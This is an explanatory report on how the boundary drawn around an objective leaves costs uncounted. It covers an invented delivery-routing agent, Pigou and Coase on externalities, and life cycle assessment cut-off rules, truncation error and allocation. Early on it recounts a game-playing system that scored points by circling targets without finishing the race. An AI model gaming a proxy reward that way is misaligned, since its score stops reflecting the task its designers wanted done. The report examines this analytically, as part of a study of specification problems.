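# How the choice of system boundary in objectives creates externalities for AI optimisers

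## Objectives, system boundaries and costs to others

An AI system that acts on the world needs a measure of better and worse results. This measure is its objective, the quantity that people train or instruct the system to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the objective is the reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this function as giving the value of every combination of a state of the world and an action.

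An optimiser is a process that searches for the actions or settings that score highest on an objective. Training a neural network is one such search, and so is running a program each night to plan delivery routes. If two delivery plans score the same, the search has no basis for choosing the one that wakes fewer people.

Most objectives are proxies, meaning simpler, measurable quantities that stand in for everything that matters. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that nobody foresaw that the system could score highly by spinning in circles around the targets without finishing the race. Finishing was an omitted attribute, meaning something that mattered but was not included in the proxy.

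The system boundary separates the effects that an account or objective counts from those it does not. A designer can draw it unintentionally, for example by writing a reward function that counts points but not whether the agent finishes.

Some effects outside the system boundary fall on other people. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone whose interests were not counted in the decision. AIER's *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?* quotes the economist George Stigler, who defined an externality as an effect on "a person who was not a party to the decision".

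### A routing agent and the people on its route

Take an invented delivery firm. Its routing agent, a program that plans the day's trips, chooses x, the share of trips that go through residential streets instead of main roads. The value of x can be anything from 0 to 1. Short cuts save time, but each extra one saves a little less, so the firm's daily gain is

G(x) = 100x − 20x².

Residents put up with noise and danger, which grow faster than the traffic does. Their daily cost, in the same units of money, is

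H(x) = 80x².

The firm gave the agent G as its objective, which does not include H. The slope of G is 100 − 40x, which is still 60 when x reaches 1, so the agent sends every trip through the residential streets. An objective that counted both G and H would be G − H = 100x − 100x². Its slope, 100 − 200x, falls to zero at x = 0.5.

| Share of trips, x | Firm's gain | Residents' cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
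| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 23.75 | 5 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 63.75 | 45 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The size of H makes no difference to what the agent does. Suppose the residents' cost were only 8x². Then x = 1 would also be the best choice with everyone counted, and the omission would do no damage to the total. Suppose it were 800x². The agent would still choose x = 1, and the net result would be −720. Nothing in the agent's behaviour, or in the score it reports, distinguishes these cases. (A theorem on omitted attributes sets out conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy ends in ruin.)

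Banning the vans from residential streets (x = 0) gives a net total of zero, the same as letting them all in. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make the general point that society need not want to eliminate every externality, only to weigh each one properly. People can disagree about how to do that. Subtracting H from G treats a unit of money as worth the same to the firm and to the residents, roughly as a utilitarian welfare function does. Under a Rawlsian function, which counts only the welfare of whoever is worst off, x = 0 would be the best choice here if the two sides started equally well off, because any van traffic makes the residents worse off.

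### Pigou's gap and Coase's reply

The economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, distinguished the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets, from its social net product, which is what everyone gets. Investors move their resources to wherever the private return is highest, which serves society only where the two products coincide. They often differ, as when someone providing a paid service incidentally harms others who have no means of enforcing compensation. Pigou mentions factory smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables and adds to the cost of washing clothes, and motor cars that wear out the roads. The social product can also exceed the private one, as when a lamp at a private door lights the street and its owner collects nothing from passers-by.

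No change to the contract between the first two people will close such a gap, because the injured party is not a party to it. Pigou therefore looked to the state, particularly to taxes and subsidies. If the delivery firm had to pay a daily charge of 80x², it would be left with 100x − 100x², which it would maximise by choosing x = 0.5.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought this framing was wrong. Economists asked how to restrain A, who harms B, but restraining A harms A. In his example, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and more doctoring meant less confectionery. The task, he wrote, is "to avoid the more serious harm". He also objected that the standard remedies, such as barring the offending business from residential districts, often lead to undesirable results. The x = 0 row of the table is an example.

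In response to the proposed tax, Ronald Coase argued that the parties might bargain. In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 worth. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep the steer away, and a rancher who refuses gives up that $3. Provided that bargaining costs nothing, the steer costs the rancher the same either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law determines only who pays whom.

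The routing example works the same way. If the firm may use the streets freely, it starts at x = 1. Cutting back to 0.5 would cost it 35 and save the residents 60, so any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. If instead the residents may forbid the vans, bargaining starts at x = 0. Moving up to 0.5 gains the firm 45 and costs the residents 20, so a payment between 20 and 45 again benefits both. Bargaining leads to 0.5 in both cases, but the residents end up much richer in the second.

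Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When those costs are high, the deal may never happen, and the starting allocation of rights then affects the outcome. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, adds that bargaining needs well-defined property rights and no important facts hidden from one side. Residents along a van route meet few of these conditions, since there are many residents and most would not know that a program had picked their street.

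When an AI agent imposes costs on others, it can be impossible to identify who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it. Taxes and liability face the same problem because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, nobody can make an actor bear a cost without first tracing it to them.

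Economists have never fully agreed on what counts as an externality. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) follows attempts to define the term through the 1950s and 1960s, and notes that Coase did not use it in his paper. Two disagreements matter for AI. The first is whether externalities must be unintended. Some writers say they must, which would exclude a harm that an operator knows about and accepts; the definition given above includes it. The second is whether to count effects that occur through prices. Pigou argued that when a better method of production undercuts an older one, the buyers' gain offsets the older producers' loss, so private and social product do not diverge. Berta reports that theorists usually leave such effects out. Korinek and Balwit include them, because an AI system that lowers wages by displacing workers can add to inequality even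 if others' gains offset the workers' losses.

### Where an account stops

Environmental analysts faced the boundary problem long before AI developers did. Life cycle assessment (LCA) adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw materials to disposal. It relates them to a functional unit, the service the product provides, such as cooling one litre of milk to 4°C for one hour.

That example comes from Cederlöf and Hornborg's *System boundaries as epistemological and ethnographic problems*, which also uses milk to show that the count has no natural end. To find the energy needed to produce a litre of milk, an analyst can count the cattle feed, the electricity for the milking machines and the diesel for the tractors. The analyst can then add the fuel that generated the electricity and the energy used to build the generator, the tractor and the fence. The count has to stop somewhere, and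 the share of the true total left out is the truncation error.

Someone who writes an objective is in much the same position. The delivery firm could count fuel, then drivers' overtime, then noise along the route, then the traffic that its vans displace onto the next street. An optimiser may merely shift a burden from one stage or process to another. Looking at the whole life cycle helps people notice such shifts, according to the international LCA standard, ISO 14040 (reproduced in Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management*, 2023).

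Few writers have joined these two literatures, so the comparison is this report's own, and it is imperfect. The LCA standard uses "system boundary" more narrowly. Its current wording, from ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), defines the term as a set of criteria for which processes belong to a product system. An LCA typically omits effects on people's livelihoods, however widely the analyst draws that boundary. The larger difference is that an LCA describes a system, while an optimiser acts on it. Leaving the tractor out of an LCA makes the total too low but doesn't change how much diesel the tractor burns, whereas a firm that leaves residents out of its optimiser's objective sends more vans down their street. The difference shrinks when a manufacturer uses LCA totals to choose between designs, because a design can then win by moving a burden outside the boundary.

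Someone also has to decide where to draw the system boundary, and that decision affects other people. Boundary critique, from the field of critical systems thinking, is the practice of exposing boundary judgements (decisions, stated or not, about which facts and which people count) and asking who gains and who loses by them. One version uses twelve questions. Cederlöf and Hornborg raise a similar concern about life cycle assessment (LCA). They argue that a narrow boundary around an apparently clean energy technology hides the land and resources it depends on elsewhere, and the emissions produced there, and so suits those who benefit from the arrangement.

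### Why a cost ends up outside

The firm might have left H out of the objective because nobody there knew of it. Perhaps its engineers never visited the affected streets. It might have known and found the cost too hard to measure, since the vans record fuel use and arrival times but not lost sleep. Or it might have preferred not to count H, because doing so would cut its daily gain from 80 to 45.

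Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield arrive at a similar list by comparing reward functions with contracts, which lawyers and economists have long regarded as unavoidably incomplete. People who draft contracts cannot think of every contingency, and covering the ones they do think of takes effort. Some terms are useless because no court could verify them. Designers of reward functions face very similar problems, including rewards that nobody yet knows how to implement. The comparison is weaker for strategic omissions, where one party to a contract keeps quiet to protect an advantage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers do not negotiate with a machine over its reward. But in the routing case the firm's advantage is over the residents, and it can gain that advantage without negotiating with its software.

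*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) sorts the causes slightly differently, into ignorance, error and a preference for immediate interests. "Error" covers false assumptions, such as a company's belief that its past hiring data represent good candidates fairly. This is closest to not knowing, but it fits none of the three reasons exactly. The categories also overlap in practice. A firm that gains 35 a day from a missing number has little incentive to measure it, and may say that the number is too hard to measure when it would simply prefer not to count it.

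### Whose cost it is

Suppose the tight corners of the residential streets also wear out the vans' tyres, and G leaves tyres out. The agent will neglect this omitted attribute just as thoroughly. But the harm falls on the firm, which is the principal (the economist's term for whoever delegates a task), so it is not an externality in the strict sense. The firm will eventually receive a bill for tyres and can then correct the objective, but it will never receive a bill for H.

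Korinek and Balwit base their account of AI alignment on a closely related distinction. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and social alignment when it also takes account of everyone else it affects. They give two versions of a hypothetical case in which a developer called Mark builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed by this side effect, which arose because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, so the system is doing what its operator wants at other people's expense. The software is identical in both versions and imposes the same externality on the public. Mark could change the objective in either version, but he wants to only in the first.

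People inside an organisation can be third parties to an objective it sets. Nokhiz and colleagues discuss a company that assigns staff to time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting, which breaks up the conversations through which they share ideas and build trust. They class the employees as external stakeholders because management set the objective without including the employees' goals. With AI agents, the people who authorise an action are often not the people it harms. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but the people affected seldom received notice or any way to challenge what the agent had done.

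## How cut-off rules in life cycle assessment leave costs uncounted

LCA analysts follow written rules about where to stop counting. The most general ones are in the standard ISO 14044 (ISO 2006), which sets out what an assessment must contain, and some industries have stricter ones. The rules let an analyst ignore a flow of material or energy that is small enough. But a product has a very large number of small flows, and nobody has measured most of them.

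### From the functional unit to the process tree

An assessment starts from the functional unit, which ISO requires to be clearly defined and measurable. In the milk-cooling example, the analyst then works out what is needed to deliver one unit, which is some electricity and a tiny fraction of a cooling tank's working life. A comparison of two tanks has to use the same unit for both, because otherwise the one that cools less milk could look cleaner.

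The next step is to draw the process tree. The tank needs sheet steel, the steel mill needs iron ore and coke, and the mine needs diesel and digging machines. Ideally the analyst follows each branch until it ends in nature, at raw materials nobody has yet processed or emissions nobody will process further.

In reality, the tree loops back on itself because the digging machines contain steel. *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026), a paper on LCA in computing, says that the full list of flows for an electronic device would be intractable even with perfect measurements. Companies also keep much of their process data secret.

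Every study starts with a boundary and a threshold, which analysts often set by habit. For crude oil, they usually trace the supply chain back only as far as the well. Michael Weinold, who studies LCA methods at ETH Zurich, points out in idw's *Making life cycle assessment more accurate* (2026) that analysts could in theory also include the oil companies' research, administration and property projects.

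### What the standards permit

Under ISO 14044, an analyst may omit a process, an input or an output only if the omission does not significantly change the study's overall conclusions. The analyst must also state each omission and explain the reasons for it. ISO lists three criteria for deciding which inputs to include:

- **Mass.** The analyst includes all the inputs that together make up more than a chosen percentage of the mass entering the product system.
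- **Energy.** The same test applies to the system's energy inputs.
- **Environmental significance.** The analyst adds inputs that matter for a particular environmental reason, even if they are light and need little energy.

ISO warns that selecting inputs by mass alone can miss important ones. An analyst who wants to claim publicly that one product is better than another must check the inputs by mass, energy and environmental significance. But ISO doesn't set the percentage below which inputs can be left out. It doesn't set the system boundary either, which is why Weinold calls LCA partly subjective.

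The European standard EN 15804, which covers environmental declarations for construction products, sets numerical cut-offs in a clause quoted in IBU's *Product Category Rules for Construction Products Part A* (2026). Analysts must include every input and output for which they have data. Where data are missing, they may leave out inputs of up to 1% of a process's primary energy use and 1% of its total mass input. The omitted inputs may not total more than 5% of energy use and mass in any one module, which is a group of life-cycle stages such as manufacture or end of life. Analysts must not use the rules "in order to hide data".

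The 5% cap on total omissions limits what an analyst can leave out more than the 1% threshold for each input does. If a factory has a few large inputs that make up 70% of its input mass and sixty small ones of 0.5% each, every small input falls below the 1% threshold. Without the cap, the analyst could drop all sixty and lose 30% of the total, but the cap limits the analyst to dropping ten. ISO's cumulative wording has a similar effect once someone has chosen a percentage.

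A designer writing an objective for an AI system could make the same mistake as a cut-off rule with no cap on the total, by considering side effects one at a time and dismissing each as tiny next to the main gain. If a delivery firm's vans disturb sixty streets, and the cost on each is worth 0.5% of the firm's gain, the designer has dismissed costs worth 30% of that gain. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the LCA standards do not address it. The arithmetic also understates the problem, since an optimiser may increase the costs the designer left out.

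EN 15804 caps the energy and mass that analysts can leave out of an assessment, but not the environmental harm. An omitted input could make up well under 5% of the mass and still cause most of a product's toxic emissions. Under the standard, analysts should take particular care over flows known to cause significant emissions, but they can rely partly on expert judgement to show that they have.

The other gap is in how manufacturers report the results. IBU has them declare "0" for the demolition stage both when demolition causes no environmental burden and when they calculated a burden but excluded it under the cut-off rule. If they expect a burden but can't calculate it, they write "ND" instead. A project report has to list the exclusions, but someone who reads only the number can't tell whether there was no burden or it was left out.

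### Proving that an unmeasured process is negligible

To know that an input is less than 1% of a total, an analyst needs some idea of both. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004), in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches*, identified this as a circularity in the ISO rules. Analysts have to show that the processes they exclude are negligible, but they often cannot guarantee this because they have never assessed those processes.

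ISO addresses this by having the analyst set the boundary in rounds. The analyst draws a first boundary, collects data, runs a sensitivity analysis to see which inputs affect the result, and then revises the boundary. This works reasonably well for an input with a rough estimate, because the analyst can double the estimate and see how the result changes. It helps much less with a process that nobody thought to include in the model.

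Mass and energy are also weak guides to what an unmeasured process might contribute. Suh (2004) explains in the thesis *Materials and energy flows in industry and ecosystem networks* that no theory or evidence guarantees that an input with a small mass has a small impact. Some inputs, such as cleaning agents used in a factory, never become part of the product. Services such as legal advice are even harder to assess by mass because they have none.

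One attempt to fix cut-off rules added price as a further criterion, so that an assessment would include an expensive input even if it was light. Its developers acknowledged that they had not proved the method valid for air emissions unrelated to energy or combustion. According to Suh, later work showed that adding price did not make assessments complete enough to guarantee valid conclusions.

Better databases have eased the problem somewhat. Inaba's *Cut-off criteria* (2026) reports that LCA databases now offer proxy data, which let analysts estimate flows they would once have excluded. But coverage is uneven, and Agez, Majeau-Bettez and colleagues note in *Lifting the veil on the correction of double counting incidents* (2020) that services are underrepresented even in ecoinvent, one of the main LCA databases.

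### Deriving the truncation error

Economists can use input-output analysis to estimate how much of a product's burden lies beyond the boundary without tracing its entire supply chain, which nobody can do. The method, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, starts from national statistics on how much each industry buys from every other industry. In an example from Agez and colleagues, the French car industry buys about €0.026 of steel and €0.002 of electricity from French suppliers for each €1 of cars it makes.

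An analyst puts all these coefficients into a square table, the matrix A, with one row and one column for each industry. A second matrix, Q, holds each industry's own burdens per euro of output, such as the energy it uses or the carbon dioxide it emits. Lenzen, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, then calculates the total burden per unit of each industry's final product as

M = Q(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse can look mysterious, but it is only a compact way of writing an endless sum:

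(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Multiplying each term by Q gives the burden of the supply chain one step at a time. The first term, Q, is the burden of the factory that makes the product. QA is the burden of the factory's direct suppliers, QA² that of the suppliers' suppliers, and so on. The sum covers every step, so loops in the supply chain cause no difficulty. An analyst who stops after n steps keeps the terms up to QAⁿ and omits the rest, and the sum of the omitted terms is the truncation error.

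The one-sector case shows how large the error can get. Suppose an economy has a single industry that needs a units of its own output to make one unit, with a between 0 and 1, and causes a direct burden q per unit. The true total is

q(1 + a + a² + …) = q/(1 − a).

Stopping after step n gives q(1 − aⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − a), so the account omits a share aⁿ⁺¹ of the total. The direct burden q cancels out, so for a given a the omitted share is the same for a dirty industry as for a clean one. Stopping after two steps omits 12.5% of the total when a = 0.5, about 34% when a = 0.7 and 51% when a = 0.8. With a = 0.7, the analyst would have to go eight steps up the chain to bring the omitted share below 5%.

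Real supply chains also branch, so tracing them back eight steps isn't feasible. In Lenzen's Australian data, assessing the direct suppliers means looking at about 100 inputs. The next step up has about 10,000 input chains, and at the same rate the step after that would have a million.

### Why the same rule can favour the wrong product

Lenzen found that even with those 10,000 chains included, an account of the energy behind a product was only 50% to 80% complete. Completeness varied widely between industries. For electricity generation, including the 100 direct suppliers was enough for an acceptable result, since a power station burns most of the energy itself. Industries that use little energy directly have most of their total energy use further upstream, where a cut-off excludes it.

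Suh reports a worse result, also from Australian accounts, in which 31% of 135 industries lost more than half of their total when the analysis left out the third tier of suppliers and everything above it. He concedes that it is a strong assumption that ordinary LCAs never go beyond the second tier. Many analysts now use LCA databases that link processes in a matrix. These cover endless loops, but only among the processes somebody has entered, so errors come more from missing processes than from missing steps in the supply chain.

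Lenzen argues that product systems converge unevenly, so truncation omits a larger share of some products' impacts than of others'. This affects the choice between products, which would change little if each lost the same share. In his example of a plastic bottle and a glass bottle, an analyst can apply the same cut-off rule to both and still account for one more completely than the other.

Here are invented figures for two bottles. Bottle A has a direct burden of 5 and a coefficient of 0.5, meaning each step up its supply chain adds half as much as the step before. Bottle B has a direct burden of 3 and a coefficient of 0.75. An analyst counts the direct burden and the first two steps upstream for both.

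| | Bottle A | Bottle B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct burden | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| One step upstream | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Two steps upstream | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| **Counted** | **8.75** | **6.94** |
| Everything further upstream | 1.25 | 5.06 |
| **True total** | **10.00** | **12.00** |

Bottle B wins the comparison even though its total environmental burden is higher, because the cut-off rule excludes more of B's burden than of the other bottle's. The analyst applied the rule consistently and honestly.

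Agez and colleagues accept the usual defence of cut-offs as generally true: truncation largely cancels out when analysts compare similar products, because these have similar suppliers. The defence fails when two goods do the same job by different means, and they cite earlier work in which the ranking changed. This matters for anyone who uses LCA totals as an objective, because a search over many designs will tend to include some that do the job by different means. The search could then pick the design with the lowest counted total even when another design has a lower full total.

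### How large the error is in practice

Agez and colleagues report that published estimates of truncation typically range from 20% to 50%. By one estimate they cite, omitting services alone makes totals about 6% too low on average. Some of the missing amount comes from inputs that analysts omit entirely, such as the IT services behind a car, and some from inputs they include but underestimate, as when they count a car's steel but not its bolts.

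These percentages are less reliable than they look, because calculating that an account is 30% short requires the complete total, which nobody has. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) reviewed the published estimates in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis* and found that most of them measure the shortfall against an artificially constructed "complete" system. They then applied different truncation models and cut-off criteria to a single input-output data set. The choice of model significantly changed the estimated error, even though the data stayed the same. Differences between databases, such as whether they included service industries, also changed it significantly.

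Ward and colleagues also found that making the cut-off criteria stricter had only a limited effect on the error. The natural reform to EN 15804, lowering its 1% threshold to 0.5%, would therefore probably help little. A likely reason is that a threshold applies only to flows the analyst has already listed. If the database contains no entry for legal advice, lowering the threshold will not add it. Ward and colleagues recommend running an input-output analysis alongside the ordinary LCA to find the large upstream contributions, then focusing effort on them.

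The 20% to 50% range therefore suggests that truncation errors are often large. Adding a uniform correction, such as 35%, to every total would be a mistake because the missing share differs from product to product, as the bottles show.

### Filling the gap with averages

Input-output tables cover the whole economy, but analysts don't use them for everything, mainly because they are coarse. Agez and colleagues point out that, depending on the table, an electric car and a diesel car can fall into the same product group, "Motor vehicles", and then have the same impact. Hybrid LCA aims to combine the coverage of these tables with the detail of process data. In tiered hybrid LCA, as described by Holden (2026) in *Hybrid life cycle assessment*, the analyst starts with detailed data on the processes closest to the product, then fills the gaps with industry averages. The analyst has to make sure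 that nothing is counted twice, such as steel that is already in the detailed data and also in the average purchases of a car maker.

Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, built a small counterexample. Their imaginary economy has five processes: growing corn, growing wheat, generating energy, making machines and making popcorn. As they invented all the data, they knew the right answer, which was 3.55 kg of carbon dioxide for 1 kg of popcorn. They then compared two flawed accounts with it:

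- **Truncated.** They removed corn growing from the model. The result fell to 2.36 kg, which is 33.7% too low.
- **Hybrid.** They filled the gap with an average for "agriculture", which merged corn and wheat. The result rose to 5.87 kg, which is 65.3% too high.

The hybrid was less accurate because of aggregation error, which comes from treating different products as one average product. In this economy, wheat causes five times as much direct carbon dioxide per dollar as corn. Corn's true figure, including its suppliers, was 2.39 kg of carbon dioxide per kg, but using the agricultural average gave 7.03 kg. When Yang and colleagues assumed much lower emissions for wheat, the average gave 2.85 kg for corn against a true 2.37 kg, and the hybrid was more accurate than the truncated account.

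A simple rule covers both versions. Leaving out a burden of size t produces an error of t. Replacing it with an estimate e produces an error of |e − t|, which is smaller as long as e is less than twice t. The agricultural average was nearly three times the truth in the first version and about 1.2 times in the second. So a rather bad estimate still beats a blank, and an estimate that is too low always does. (With several gaps it gets more complicated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.)

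Pomponi and Lenzen (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, replied that the five-process economy was unrealistic. When they gave it more realistic links between industries, the truncation error outweighed the aggregation error. They checked realism using the dominant eigenvalue of the economy's matrix, which sets how quickly contributions shrink far up the supply chain, as *a* does in the one-sector case. Their altered economy had an eigenvalue close to those of real economies, and the original did not.

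In Yang and colleagues' example economy, the dominant eigenvalue works out to about 0.12. Popcorn making and the two steps upstream of it account for more than 98% of popcorn's emissions, compared with only 50% to 80% for Lenzen's Australian industries. Supply chains this short leave little upstream burden to omit, so the example produces a large truncation error only because it deletes a main ingredient.

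The reply seems right about typical cases, but it doesn't remove the counterexample. The two titles are compatible, since hybrid LCA can "likely" be more accurate without "necessarily" being so. Which method is more accurate in a given study depends on what is missing and how well the average represents it. Yang and colleagues suggest electricity as a good candidate for hybrid treatment, because input-output tables usually give it an industry of its own. They are much more doubtful about a missing cabbage, which an analyst might have to represent with the average for all agriculture. A more general answer would require a broad comparison on real products, and there is no complete process database to check the results against.

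### Errors that lean one way and errors that scatter

Another argument for hybrid methods is that truncation always lowers the total, while input-output errors can raise or lower it. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, simulated these input-output errors by repeatedly adding random errors to the Australian tables. Most of the individual coefficients had standard errors of 20% to 80%, but the totals had standard errors of only about 10% to 20%, because each total adds up many coefficients whose errors partly cancel. Lenzen concluded that this uncertainty is often smaller than the truncation error of even a detailed study that goes three steps upstream.

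The simulation left out errors caused by price differences between buyers, because data on prices were lacking. Input-output tables record money, so an analyst has to assume that a dollar always buys the same physical amount, but an aluminium smelter and a travel agency pay different prices for electricity. Lenzen avoided part of the problem by using physical units for energy and water supply.

This assumption would matter more if somebody used the result as an optimisation target. A purchasing program that had to minimise a burden calculated from industry averages per euro would not improve its score by switching to a cleaner supplier in the same industry, but it would by switching to a cheaper one, even if that supplier was dirtier. Aggregation would therefore reward low prices, whereas truncation would reward moving burdens upstream. None of the studies above tested such a program, so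 this is a deduction from how the method works.

Wider coverage also brings in items that some people would say don't belong. Suh describes a German study of a passenger car in which input-output analysis gave ammonia emissions some forty times higher than process analysis did. Almost all of the difference came from food eaten in company lunchrooms and at business meals along the supply chain. German law requires larger companies to have lunchrooms, so those lunches are counted in the statistics as part of industry, while a lunch brought from home is counted as private consumption. A more complete input-output table wouldn't settle whether the assessment of a car should include lunch, because that isn't a question of accuracy.

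### Methods and standards in 2026

Weinold and Majeau-Bettez showed that four established hybrid LCA methods reduce mathematically to two, and they recommend when to use each. One of the four, the path-exchange method, replaces individual supply chains in the input-output data with detailed figures. Weinold (2026) proved that this method has no distinct mathematical advantage over methods that work on the whole matrix. According to the idw release, this work is a first step towards open-source software for people without much mathematics.

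The ISO rules have changed less. ISO last reviewed and confirmed the 2006 edition of ISO 14044 in 2022. Portail Qualité's *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) still listed that edition as current in August 2026, with amendments from 2017 and 2020. The only LCA standard it listed as under development concerns chain-of-custody models, which track materials from one owner to the next.

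Carbon accounting may change sooner. XBRL International's *ISO and GHG Protocol advance joint product level GHG accounting standard* reports that in February 2026 ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol named the members of a joint group that will merge their two standards for product carbon footprints. More than 450 people or organisations had applied to join.

The choice of boundary can also have direct economic effects. idw gives the example of the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which puts a carbon price on certain imports, so a producer could save money by moving emissions to an uncounted stage.

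## Shared burdens and knock-on effects, with the footprint of AI models as a case

An oil refinery makes several fuels, so even if its operator knows its emissions to the tonne, analysts can disagree about how much to assign to a litre of diesel. A size threshold doesn't settle this, because the emissions are large and already measured. Analysts can also disagree about whether to ask what share of today's emissions belongs to the diesel or how emissions would change if drivers bought less of it.

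### Splitting a shared burden

Allocation means dividing a burden among the products that share it. The analyst usually picks a property that all the products have, such as mass, and divides the burden in proportion to it. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, explains that the choice of property depends on the process. A refinery's products all have a mass, an energy content and a price. For a steel mill that also sells its waste heat, only price works, because heat has no mass and steel is not sold for its energy content.

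The argument for splitting the burden by price is that companies run a process for the profit they expect, so a product's price is a rough guide to its part in causing the pollution. This doesn't apply to a municipal sewage plant, which nobody runs for profit. Critics also object that the results change with the market, although averaging prices over several years reduces this problem.

American corn ethanol plants make ethanol, an animal feed called distillers' grains, and a little corn oil, which can be turned into biodiesel. For each kilogram of oil, they produce about 35 kg of ethanol and 30 kg of feed. Splitting the burden by mass would assign about 45% of it to the feed. In *Influence of corn oil recovery on life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions*, Wang, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave the feed 37% of the emissions when they split by energy content, but 21% when they started from market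 value, because the feed is cheap.

They calculated the emissions of both fuels in four ways, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e) per megajoule of fuel:

| Method | Corn ethanol | Corn oil biodiesel |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 61 | No burden |
| Marginal | 62 | 14 |
| Market value, then energy content | 59 | 59 |
| Energy content, process by process | 46 | 45 |

The plant is the same in every row. Displacement is a form of system expansion, which widens the boundary to avoid splitting the burden. Under displacement, ethanol carries all the emissions but gets a credit for the products that its by-products replace, such as soy biodiesel. The marginal method assigns biodiesel made from the recovered oil only the emissions from recovering that oil and turning it into fuel.

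The choice matters financially because American fuel policies award credits according to these scores, and Wang and colleagues note that the credits can determine whether a biofuel is profitable. They also warn of double counting. If the ethanol producer has already claimed the credit for replacing soy biodiesel, the biodiesel producer should not claim it again, but most buyers of credits don't trace where the oil came from.

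Emissions can also disappear between accounts. Suppose the fuel producers split by energy content and assign 37% of the emissions to the feed, while the feed seller splits by market value and accepts only 21%. Both are using a recognised method, but 16% of the emissions are now in nobody's account. (This is an inference from the published shares, and no study here reports it happening.)

### Scrap that arrives free of burden

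Recycling raises the same problem, because several products use the same material one after another. *Modeling recycling in life cycle assessment* (Ekvall, Björklund and colleagues, 2020) compares twelve ways to handle it and reports that the debate has run since the early 1990s without consensus.

The simplest is the recycled-content convention, also called the simple cut-off, although it has nothing to do with size. A product made from scrap carries the burden of the recycling process but none of the burden of the original mining and smelting, which stays with the first product. For any product, the burden of its material is

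E = (1 − r)V + rC + (1 − s)D,

where V is the burden of making new material, C that of recycling and D that of disposal. The product contains a share r of recycled material, and a share s of its material goes on to be recycled after use.

Ekvall and colleagues illustrate this with made-up values of V = 12, C = 4 and D = 6 for a material that passes through three products. The first product is assigned a burden of 12, the second 4 and the third 10. These add up to 26, the total burden of making the material once, recycling it twice and disposing of it once.

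The incentives are less satisfactory. If the first manufacturer makes its product recyclable, its own account improves by D = 6, but the real gain could be as large as V + D − C = 14 if the recycled material fully replaces new material. For steel, aluminium and copper, disposal causes little harm, so the manufacturer gets almost no credit for a large benefit. Burning waste paper for energy can even have a net environmental benefit, which makes D negative. The manufacturer's account then gets worse when people recycle the paper, even if recycling would be better overall.

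A buyer of scrap has the opposite incentive. Switching from new material to scrap improves its account by V − C = 8. That is reasonable if the scrap would otherwise go to waste, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol recommends the convention where supply exceeds demand. But if other firms would have bought all the scrap anyway, they have to use new material instead, and the total burden doesn't fall. A purchasing program that minimised E would still buy the scrap.

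The LCA database ecoinvent moved away from this convention in version 3. Its developers wrote that the old approach had left the data on recycled materials "missing a key input". The new approach assigns recycled material a small fraction of the burden from its previous life.

### What belongs to a product and what a decision changes

Ekvall distinguishes two kinds of life cycle assessment (LCA). An attributional LCA estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product. A consequential LCA estimates how making and using the product changes those burdens, including through responses elsewhere in the economy.

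Attributional and consequential studies need different data. Imagine a grid that supplies 80 kWh from hydropower at 10 g of carbon dioxide per kWh and 20 kWh from gas at 400 g per kWh. An attributional study would use the average, which is 88 g per kWh. But suppose the dams are already running at full capacity, so the gas plant has to supply any extra electricity. A consequential study of a new factory would then use the marginal figure, 400 g per kWh.

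The averages add up to the grid's actual emissions of 8,800 g, whereas applying the marginal rate to all 100 kWh would give 40,000 g. So consequential results can't be used to divide up the total, and a buyer can't use attributional results to predict what a purchase will cause.

The consequential result can also be lower than the attributional one. A Swedish plant that produces heat and electricity together emits carbon dioxide, but its electricity replaces other generation, so a consequential study of the heat subtracts the emissions that generation would have produced. In a newsprint study described by Cederlöf and Hornborg, a paper mill considered replacing pulp made from wood chips with pulp made from recycled paper. Sawmills would produce the chips as a by-product whatever the mill did, so the result depended on what else people would do with them. The study found that such indirect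 effects can counteract the direct ones.

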